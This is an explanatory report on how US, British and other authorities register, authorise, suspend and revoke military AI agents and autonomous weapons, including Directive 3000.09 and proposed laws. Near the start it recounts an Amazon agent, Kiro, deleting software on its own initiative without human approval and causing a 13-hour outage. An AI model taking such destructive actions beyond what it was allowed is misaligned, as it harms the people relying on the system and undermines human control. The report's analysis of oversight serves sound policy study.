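# Registering, authorising and revoking autonomous military AI agents: who holds the authority and who answers for its use

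## What military AI agents are, and what it means to register, authorise and revoke one

A military AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions to pursue a goal for an armed force. The goal may be anything from completing a travel form to finding a target to strike, and the agent may or may not have a weapon attached. The United States began to field such agents in large numbers in 2026. Someone has to decide which agents may exist on military systems, what each may do, and when that permission ends. Armed forces have long made such decisions about vehicles, weapons and people, and are now working out how to make them about software.

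An AI agent carries out instructions, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An agent might reply to emails, update software, or gather sources and draft a report from them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) makes this distinction and describes an outage involving Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent. Kiro reportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a piece of software was to delete it and start again. It could do so without human approval, whereas a chatbot could only have suggested the deletion for a person to carry out. The outage lasted 13 hours.

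An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the United States, a Pentagon policy called Directive 3000.09 governs these weapons. Some military AI agents are autonomous weapon systems, such as a drone that runs on an AI model, plans its own search and chooses what to hit. Other agents are not weapons, such as one that hunts intruders on a computer network or drafts a plan for a staff officer. Some autonomous weapon systems contain no agent, such as a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by fixed rules.

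Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions and not to a system as a whole. A drone may navigate by itself and still wait for a person to release its weapon. They want anyone who calls a system autonomous to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in operations. This matters for record-keeping because a software change that switches on one more function can turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon system without any change to the airframe.

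### Agents in service in 2026

US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, is building agents to do the jobs of its own staff. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians. By August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work on the Pentagon's network every day. It has not said exactly how many agents make up an element. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported in October that the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. The agents work first in an isolated test environment and later on the Army's part of the live network, while people check what they do. Lt. Gen.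 Christopher Eubank, who heads the command and was describing his own programme, said that no agent had strayed yet and that humans still carried all the risk. He also said that the command means to loosen the guardrails step by step.

Agent Network is much closer to the use of force. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and put options before a commander within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America, and the software firms Palantir and Lumbra supply technology for it, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change.) The department states that Agent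 Network does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, it is not an autonomous weapon system, though its agents still shape which options a commander sees first and how soon. Agent Network was still in development when it launched, and the CDAO describes a phased approach, with a framework for agents first and initial targeting agents within the first year. Neither account gives a number of agents.

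The largest published count by far comes from office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, opened in December 2025. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the higher weekly figure. Both figures came from senior officials, and they are inconsistent unless the officials were counting different things.

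The portal includes Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets anyone in the department build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. Breaking Defense reported in April that people had built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and run them in 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. That is about eleven sessions per agent, and since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many of the others must have hardly been used. By June the CDAO (2026) counted "hundreds of thousands" of agents. These agents handle unclassified material, but officials said at the conference Harper covered that they also intend to put the most advanced commercial models on secret and top-secret networks.

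### Four separate acts

Suppose a brigade on a river border wants an agent that watches video from three patrol drones, flags vehicles near the crossings, and sends a drone back for a second look. The agent and the numbers that follow are invented.

Registration puts the agent on the official record but does not yet allow it to do anything. The brigade's intelligence section applies to the body that keeps the register, which enters the agent under a unique number and records its software version, the name of the officer who must answer for it, and the most it may ever be allowed to do.

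Authorisation is the decision to let a registered agent perform stated actions, in stated places, for a stated time. An official permits the river agent to read three video feeds and redirect three drones along forty kilometres of river for ninety days. The agent may not pass a location to the artillery. It receives a credential that proves its identity cryptographically, and the drones' control system ignores any command sent without it.

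In the fifth week, the agent begins to flag fishing boats as military craft. The commander suspends its permission to redirect drones but lets it keep access to the video. A suspension is temporary and can cover only some of an agent's permissions. The authorisation still stands, so if testers find and fix a small fault, the agent can resume redirecting drones without a new application.

Revocation goes further by ending the authorisation altogether. The authorising official revokes if the testers conclude that the fault lies deep in the model. The agent then needs a new approval before it acts again, even if the brigade claims to have repaired it by the next morning. The entry remains in the register because an investigator may need to find out a year later who was answerable for the agent in that fifth week.

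Partial suspension is more complicated than a single on/off switch, but it lets a commander act early, while the evidence is still thin. A commander who can only turn an agent fully on or fully off will hesitate to turn it off in the middle of an operation. Separate acts also leave a clearer record. If the ninety days had merely run out, the agent would have stopped too, but nobody would have made a finding that anything was wrong with it.

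Current American practice combines some of these acts. In remarks at an August conference, reported in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, Eubank said that each of the Army's cyber agents has a work role and a job qualification record, goes through training, and then carries out a mission while a human watches. The qualification record resembles a register entry, and the gradual loosening of guardrails resembles authorisation in stages. Eubank said that agents are retrained when they make mistakes, but he described no point at which an agent loses its permission for good.

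Agents on GenAI.mil, by contrast, have an "authorization to operate", the Pentagon's standard security approval for information systems, at a level that covers sensitive unclassified data. People were building about 3,000 agents a day in the first weeks, far too many for an official to examine each one, so in practice the approval must cover both the tool and whatever people make with it. It gives some assurance about how the platform protects data, but very little about whether a particular agent should, for example, send emails on a colonel's behalf.

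### Why an agent is harder to register than a truck or a soldier

An agent can be copied to fifty places in a morning, whereas a truck has one chassis number and can be in only one place. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises that people who build an agent on GenAI.mil can share it with their teams "for immediate deployment". If a second brigade copies the river agent and points it at a city, the code is the same, but the officer in charge, the place and the people at risk are different. A register with one entry for the program would not record the agent's use in the city.

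Agents also change. A supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, and the Army's cyber agents change through their own retraining, so the agent that returns to the network after a mistake differs slightly from the one that passed the test. Soldiers also change as they learn, but they do so slowly, and their commanders have a lifetime's experience of how people change.

Some agents start other agents to handle parts of a job. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*, Mallory Sword Glenn of Okta, a company that sells identity software, said that investigators need to see, at every step in such a chain, which agent acted and which human was behind it. Sword Glenn added that checks on agents are currently weak because agents often lack valid, unique identities. Okta has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the Marine Corps' AI lead,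 Christopher Clark, described a similar problem. Marines are now building tools that go through their email, and such an agent can access everything its Marine can. Unless the agent has its own identity, a system log may not show whether the agent or the Marine opened a file.

The intelligence agencies have the same problem. Their chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, told a conference in August that the government has no unified identity system for AI agents across agencies, and that the remedy under discussion is a sort of digital birth certificate for each one. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) gives Cossa's account of why this matters. Under "zero trust", the security doctrine that the Pentagon and the agencies follow, every user and device must prove its identity and gets as little access as possible, but an agent that works independently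 needs a great deal of access. Cossa's office planned to begin trials of an identity service in the autumn of 2026. DefenseScoop reported that the Army wants a complete automatic record of every action by the network-defence agents it is buying. Such a record is most useful after something has gone wrong, and only if investigators can tell whose actions it shows.

### The parties

The sponsor is the unit or office that requests an agent it wants to use. In the river example, this is the brigade's intelligence section. The registrar keeps the register and admits agents to it. An authorising official decides what a registered agent may do. A commander uses the agent in operations and will often be the first to notice that it is misbehaving.

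The supplier makes the agent or the model underneath it. On GenAI.mil, the suppliers are Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Testers check whether an agent does what its sponsor promised. The legislature writes the law, approves the funding and can demand an account. Congress demanded one in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a Pentagon team to assess major AI systems by 2028, followed by a briefing to Congress, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

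Not every scheme has all these parts. Annett and Giordano divide oversight among the designers who write a system's basic logic, the commanders who set the mission and its ethical bounds, and the field supervisors who can override the system in real time. None of them has the job of refusing an agent entry.

In practice, one office may also hold several of these roles. The Pentagon's AI office leads Agent Network, runs the GenAI.mil portal, has its own test and evaluation staff, and heads the assessment team that Congress ordered. It recently became the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only its two most senior officials. Pentagon spokespeople would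 not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. The number of offices involved may also grow, since the Pentagon is setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Whether anyone keeps a single register

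No armed force appears to have publicly described a single register that covers all its agents. The public evidence is mostly American, so this is less certain for other countries, and a force could well keep such a register secretly. But American officials' comments suggest that the United States does not have one. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and conceded that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

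The nearest thing is a Marine Corps plan to build a registry showing who has which agent and who is using it. Clark described the plan at the forum that GovCIO Media & Research covered, and said that ideally the registry would also reduce the number of agents. Work was to begin at a five-day hackathon in late October 2026, which the U.S. Marine Corps' *Convening of a United States Marine Corps (USMC) Artificial Intelligence Hackathon* opened to the other services, industry and universities. Clark hoped to have the registry in use by the end of the year. But it would be a Marine Corps registry, while GenAI.mil serves every service. If a Marine shared an agent with an Army unit, the registry could list the Marine but not the Army users.

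## How the United States approves autonomous weapons, and which agents its rules miss

The United States appears to have no general procedure for approving military AI agents, but it does have one for autonomous weapon systems, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department replaced it in January 2023. The current version requires a senior review, in which three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before troops use it. The review is thorough for the weapons it covers, but few of the agents now in service are among them. In 2026 both the president and members of Congress set out to change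 the review.

### The two approvals

Suppose the brigade on the river border now wants to fit its patrol drones with small warheads and let the agent choose which vehicles to hit. The agent and the drones together would be an autonomous weapon system. The Army, as the brigade's parent service, would have to submit the weapon for review to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. The reviewers are supported by a working group with members from the Pentagon's legal, testing, acquisition and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. Only government employees and serving troops may sit on it, so suppliers are excluded. The Army could ask the group beforehand whether the drones need the review.

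The first approval comes before "formal development", which begins in a major programme at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits itself to engineering a product, and in a smaller one after the preliminary design review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. At this stage they examine a design and plans. The drones must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intends, or else break it off or get further input from the operator. The design and the Army's intended use of it must take account of the danger to people and things that are not targets. The officials also verify that the design guards against failure, tampering and cyberattack, that the Army has planned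 realistic tests and has plans to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering. The officials now need results, whereas plans were enough for the first approval. The Army must have demonstrated that trained operators can exercise judgment with the actual controls, understand what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off. Testers must have assessed the drones under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool them. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. The Army needs a way to monitor changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the use of the drones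 that could lead to failures, and lawyers must have completed a full review. Monitoring and reprogramming are probably the most useful of these requirements for an agent, because its behaviour depends so heavily on its model and data.

The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how it was acquired. So the Army could not avoid the second approval by calling the armed drones a prototype and sending them to the border. But it could use them in tests, exercises and experiments without that approval.

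*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. The standard does not require a person to approve every shot, and people may exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide where to send a weapon, against what, and for how long. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text does not support this, since its senior review exists so that officials can approve some weapons that engage targets without further input from an operator.

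The officials approve a type of weapon for a range of uses. Commanders decide on specific deployments, such as whether three drones may patrol forty kilometres of river for ninety days, and must stay within the approval. The approval has no expiry date, and the directive does not set up a central list of approved weapons.

### Exemptions, changes and waivers

Some weapons skip the senior review, though they still need testing, a legal review and the normal approvals for buying weapons:

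- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles and drones;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, on the same two conditions;
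- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer.

The case for these exemptions is fairly strong, because a ship's gun has seconds to hit an incoming missile and the person supervising it can stop it. The exemptions don't cover a gun that defends a base by choosing people to shoot at, or the armed river drones, which hunt for vehicles instead of defending anything. When a service concludes that its weapon is exempt, the department's purchasing rules must require it to record that conclusion in writing, before development and again before fielding. But the directive does not require the three officials to check it.

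An approved weapon needs a new senior review, at both stages, if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. Suppose the supplier replaces the model in the armed river drones. If the drones still attack the same vehicles in the same place, the Army could argue that the old approval covers the new model. That would be harder to argue if the Army also moved the drones to a city or added people on foot to the list of targets. Much depends on how broadly the officials worded the first approval. Smaller changes still require testing, directed by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to make sure that critical safety features work as before.

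The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries involved. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. The weapon should therefore still be tested before it reaches troops, but in a war those tests may be short, and no reviewing official could reject them as inadequate.

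Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires Congress to be notified of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, added this duty to title 10 of the United States Code, which covers the armed forces. The duty is in force, and AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives 18 December 2025 as the date of signature. It applies only to waivers, so if the department decides that a weapon is semi-autonomous and therefore needs no waiver, Section 1061 gives Congress no notice of it.

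The directive has no clause for revoking an approval. The defence secretary can order any weapon out of use, a commander can decline to use one, and an operator can switch it off. But nobody is specifically responsible for checking whether an approved weapon still meets the standard and sending it back to the three officials if it doesn't.

### The agents outside the directive

An exempt weapon is still subject to the directive's rules on testing and design, but some other systems fall outside the directive entirely. These include mines, unguided munitions, cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and anything that is not a weapon system. Nearly every agent known to be in American service belongs to one of the last three groups. The Army's network-defence agents are cyberspace capabilities. The river agent directed unarmed platforms before its drones were armed. The agents on GenAI.mil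 are not weapon systems because they draft and summarise documents.

The directive's purpose explains much of what it leaves out. Its guidelines are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, and an agent that fills in travel claims has little to do with that. The exclusion of cyberspace capabilities is harder to justify on safety grounds, since an agent that attacks a network could shut down equipment that civilians depend on. Cyber operations are probably excluded because they have their own chain of approval.

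Agents that the directive doesn't cover get the same approvals as other Pentagon software. The main one is the authorization to operate, which GenAI.mil already has. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also sets rules for how the department develops software. Davies signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The Pentagon's AI office also has some authority over agents on its own platforms.

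A security approval does not establish how often the river agent mistakes a fishing boat for a military craft, or whether the commander knows how often. A lawyer also might not look at how the brigade will use the agent's reports.

Some broader rules are planned. The 2026 defence act created an AI Futures Steering Committee, through which senior officials will write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In June 2026 the president ordered a policy, due within 90 days, for AI in all national security systems, including reporting requirements. For the Army's cyber agents and the agents on GenAI.mil, that policy could matter much more than any new version of Directive 3000.09.

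### An agent that only recommends targets

The boundary is least clear for agents that recommend targets and leave the firing to people. Suppose the brigade lifts its ban on passing locations to the artillery. The river agent now picks out vehicles in the video, ranks them, and sends the list to an officer, who chooses one and orders the guns to fire.

There are two ways to read the directive here. If the agent is planning software, separate from the guns, it is not a weapon system and the directive does not apply to it. If the agent, the drones and the guns form a single weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the definition expressly includes weapons that identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank them, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. Neither reading leads to a senior review, but only the second would require the Army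 to test the whole arrangement, train the officer in its limits and have lawyers examine it. The department's statement that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own is compatible with both readings.

If an agent sends a new target every ninety seconds and an officer approves each one in ten seconds, the officer still selects every target, so the system stays in the same category. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. This pace is realistic. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude model helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear from this account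 whether an AI model recommended the school. But an agent working from an old list of buildings would repeat such an error faster than human staff could, and an officer with ten seconds to decide would be unlikely to catch it.

The category changes when the officer stops choosing particular targets. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, but a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as one. If the officer approves all trucks of one type near the crossings for the next two hours, and the agent's choices go directly to guns that fire automatically, the machine is selecting the targets, so the whole arrangement is an autonomous weapon system and needs the full senior review.

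The directive forbids commanders to let a system operate in this way without approval. But the change might be a single software setting, and the rule protects people only if someone in the brigade notices it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. For agents like this one, the most helpful update would state when planning software counts as part of the weapon it feeds.

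### The rewrite that the president ordered

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Section 3(a) gives the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The memorandum gives little detail about the new version, which should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The new version should also fit the administration's general policy on military AI, which calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. That policy also bars suppliers from keeping the power to disable what they sell. The memorandum does not name approvers for autonomous weapons or order a weaker review.

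The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the published rule. The department may have changed its practice without announcing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained "a lot more continuity here than change" and that work on the update had begun before the memorandum. Jack Shanahan, another veteran of such work, considered 90 days a tight deadline. Horowitz also told NOTUS that the 2023 version was adaptable to new technology, and that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He has some stake in seeing his own work last, but his trust in the armed forces is reasonable to the extent that commanders don't want drones that hit their own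 side. The military has less interest in reliability where the people at risk are foreign civilians.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date six months after its adoption. That is a good reason to review the policy every year. But a yearly review also means the department could change the rule that restrains it every year at its own discretion, which is largely why some senators want the review written into law.

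### The HALO Act

The most detailed of the bills is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), known as the HALO Act or S. 4697, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 8 June. It would keep the same approvers, and its main effect would be to fix them in law so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own. Section 4(a) makes the defence secretary responsible for ensuring that each covered weapon gets its approvals. Under section 4(b), the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman must "jointly verify" a list of requirements before development. Under section 4(c), the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering in the review before fielding. The lists closely follow those in the directive, except that a designated commander must hold ultimate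 control over the use of force.

Section 4(d) would require new reviews more often. A modified weapon would need one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "materially differ" from those of the approved version. The section would drop the directive's further condition that the change must fall outside the scope of the old approval. This would make it much harder for the Army to replace the model in its armed drones without going back to the three officials.

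Section 4(e) of the bill keeps most of the exemptions but narrows two. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt only if it lacked the capability to work autonomously, whereas the directive bases the exemption on how the department intends to use the weapon. A drone with an autonomous mode that nobody plans to switch on could be exempt today but not under the bill. Defensive weapons for bases and crewed platforms would lose their exemption if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. They would then need a demonstrated ability to distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings.

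Section 6 would add realistic civilian behaviour to the trials, require cyber tests every quarter, and have the testing director keep a central repository of failures and incidents. Section 5 would have the AI office write guidance on tests in which a team tries to manipulate the weapon.

The bill would do little to regulate agents that are not weapons. It defines autonomous weapon systems more broadly than the directive does, covering weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets rather than "select and engage" them. But section 10 excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The last exclusion might not apply to the river agent, which also ranks its targets, but the agent would still be excluded if it did not count as part of a weapon. Section 10 does not mention the testing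 rules in section 6, so an offensive cyber agent that met the definition of a weapon system would skip the senior review but still have to be tested. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

The bill has no waiver for urgent need. Within 180 days of the act taking effect, the secretary would have to review all covered weapons already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that the secretary could not certify. This requirement is the closest thing to revocation in any of these texts. However, the certification covers design, testing and prohibited uses but not the senior review, so the secretary would not have to stop using a weapon just because it had never had that review. The bill also calls for a justification if a weapon stays in use while the department fixes it, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate halt. After this first review, the secretary would report twice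 a year on weapons that fail to comply, and could give reasons for keeping them in use.

### The 2027 defence bill

The annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year, is a more likely route into law than a separate act. Liang traces the Senate Armed Services Committee's version mainly to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from one by Mark Kelly. The Republican majority accepted these provisions into the base text. The committee's bill would write the existing senior review into law, along with criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons, stop them and take manual control, and the weapons would have to record how they selected targets. Like the HALO Act, the bill provides for a repository of incidents, which would also cover near misses. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear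 weapon.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would in effect forbid lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would make the directive's vague phrase a statutory limit. The list of required controls makes the phrase somewhat more specific, but as NOTUS points out, the bill does not describe the judgment itself. An officer who approves a target every ninety seconds could comply with every listed requirement. The committee's text also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely supports its plans for software agents.

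The House committee's version is less detailed. It would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave most of the choices to the department.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on that bill and the Senate committee's version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still had differences. The bill was not yet law, because both chambers had to pass a final text and the president had to sign it. The Senate committee's rules may not have survived the negotiations. The first two parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and on research and testing, include sections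 on autonomy in uncrewed ships and on standards for counter-drone weapons, but none with a title that refers to the senior review. This is weak evidence that the rules were dropped, because last year's act put its waiver rule and its AI provisions in later parts.

The table compares the rule in force with the two more detailed proposals.

| | Directive 3000.09 and Section 1061 (in force) | HALO Act (introduced June 2026) | Senate committee's defence bill (June 2026) |
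|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Before development: under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman. Before fielding: under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | The same officials, by law | The existing process, by law |
| Who tests | The service or agency that owns the weapon; the testing director evaluates weapons under that office's oversight | The same, with more tests; the testing director approves operational test plans | The testing director must ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies |
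| Who may waive | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need | No waiver | None in the summaries by Liang and NOTUS |
| Who is told | Congress, about waivers | Congress, twice a year, about serious incidents and weapons that do not comply | Congress, about incidents and details of testing |
| Who may withdraw approval | Nobody named | Nobody named, but the secretary must stop using weapons that fail the first compliance review | Nobody named in the same two summaries |

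Both proposals lean heavily on the testing director, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Whether to make the review faster or stricter

The case for faster approval starts with adversaries. Rounds wants policy to take account of what they are introducing to battle, and NSPM-11 says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI. Collecting six signatures from some of the busiest people in the Pentagon takes time. Slow approval could also make agents less safe, because they need frequent updates. If each update has to wait for a new senior review, troops may spend months using an older model with faults that engineers have already fixed in a newer one. The HALO Act's stricter rule on modified weapons could cause such delays.

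The senior review probably does not cause most of the delay, though. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons, a process that *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as historically lengthy. Yet a weapon that shoots down drones to protect a base or a ship, under an operator's supervision, is already exempt from the senior review, so its delays must come mainly from elsewhere in the purchasing system. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many weapons have gone through the review or how long it took. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much time a looser rule would save.

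The department is also creating posts whose holders will want new weapons quickly. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The 2023 directive does not include that manager among the officials who sign off in the senior review, but the rewritten directive could.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to object to any hurried revision of the directive that would shorten testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). His office published some of his questions, which he wanted answered by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the department had considered that an adversary might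 deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn a host country against American bases. The directive already requires testers to consider enemy interference with a weapon, but none of the listed checks clearly covers the political use of an accident.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, draws on his own mistake to argue that machines should inform decisions to fire but not make them. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The story could also support the opposite conclusion, since a human with excellent information made the wrong call, and Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. His stronger argument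 is that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in a street where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot.

If Ramos is right about that, the time officials spend on a review should depend on where the weapon will operate. The directive already requires a new review when the intended environment changes substantially, and the HALO Act would go further by removing an exemption in populated areas. The three officials could approve armed drones fairly quickly for an empty stretch of river but demand much more evidence before the same drones flew over a town.

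## How other states and international bodies divide the authority

British rules for military AI cover office assistants as well as weapons, so they apply to many of the agents that the American senior review does not cover. Australia has published principles for military AI but has not yet told commanders in detail how to apply them. No international body registers or approves military AI agents, and UN talks in November 2026 ended without a commitment to binding rules even for autonomous weapons. Each state therefore decides for itself which agents to trust. This becomes difficult when allies use one another's agents in the same operation.

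### Britain: approval according to risk

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to AI that recognises objects in surveillance video, suggests courses of action to a commander, or helps with personnel work. It leaves out public search engines, predictive text, and common office tools whose output carries little risk. JSP 936 would cover the river agent both while it only watched video and once its drones carried warheads.

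Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officer must ensure that all the organisation's AI projects have suitable checks. Each year, the organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence that auditors can check. According to the UK Defence Journal, every major organisation in the ministry had appointed such an officer by the time of a 2025 progress report.

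JSP 936 spreads responsibility among the people who supply an agent's data, design its software, approve it and operate it, so the senior officer does not answer personally for everything it does. Each project must state who is ultimately accountable in every agreed context of use. If the river agent moved to a city, the project would have to re-examine the controls and the lines of responsibility. When an agent passes from its developers to a fighting unit, the outgoing senior officer must check that the new organisation has proper accountability in place, and the incoming officer must accept the risk of using the agent. This makes it harder for the developers and the unit to blame each other later.

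The senior officer may still not know about every agent. JSP 936 requires people who run medium-risk or high-risk projects to inform the officer, but not people who run low-risk ones. The ministry advises its organisations to identify the AI they use, develop or plan, but does not require them to enter it all in a central register.

The level of approval depends on a risk rating, which combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is.

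| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate the decision |

The rating measures the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. Suppose the British Army rates the armed river drones as critical because they might hit a civilian car. Engineers then block them from firing near the bridges, and the Army lowers the rating to moderate. The Army could now approve the drones itself, even if nobody has shown that the block works when an enemy jams the drones' navigation. Counting safeguards is reasonable, since otherwise a well-protected system would need the same approval as an unprotected one. But it gives an organisation that wants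 an agent a reason to be optimistic about its own safeguards.

JSP 936 recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects but does not require one. Weapons and contentious uses are supposed to get special attention, but the wording seems to oblige a team to refer them to the ministry's AI policy unit only when the rating is already high enough for top-level approval. Outsiders also cannot see exactly how teams are supposed to calculate a rating. The toolkit is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a research project with the ministry's laboratory.

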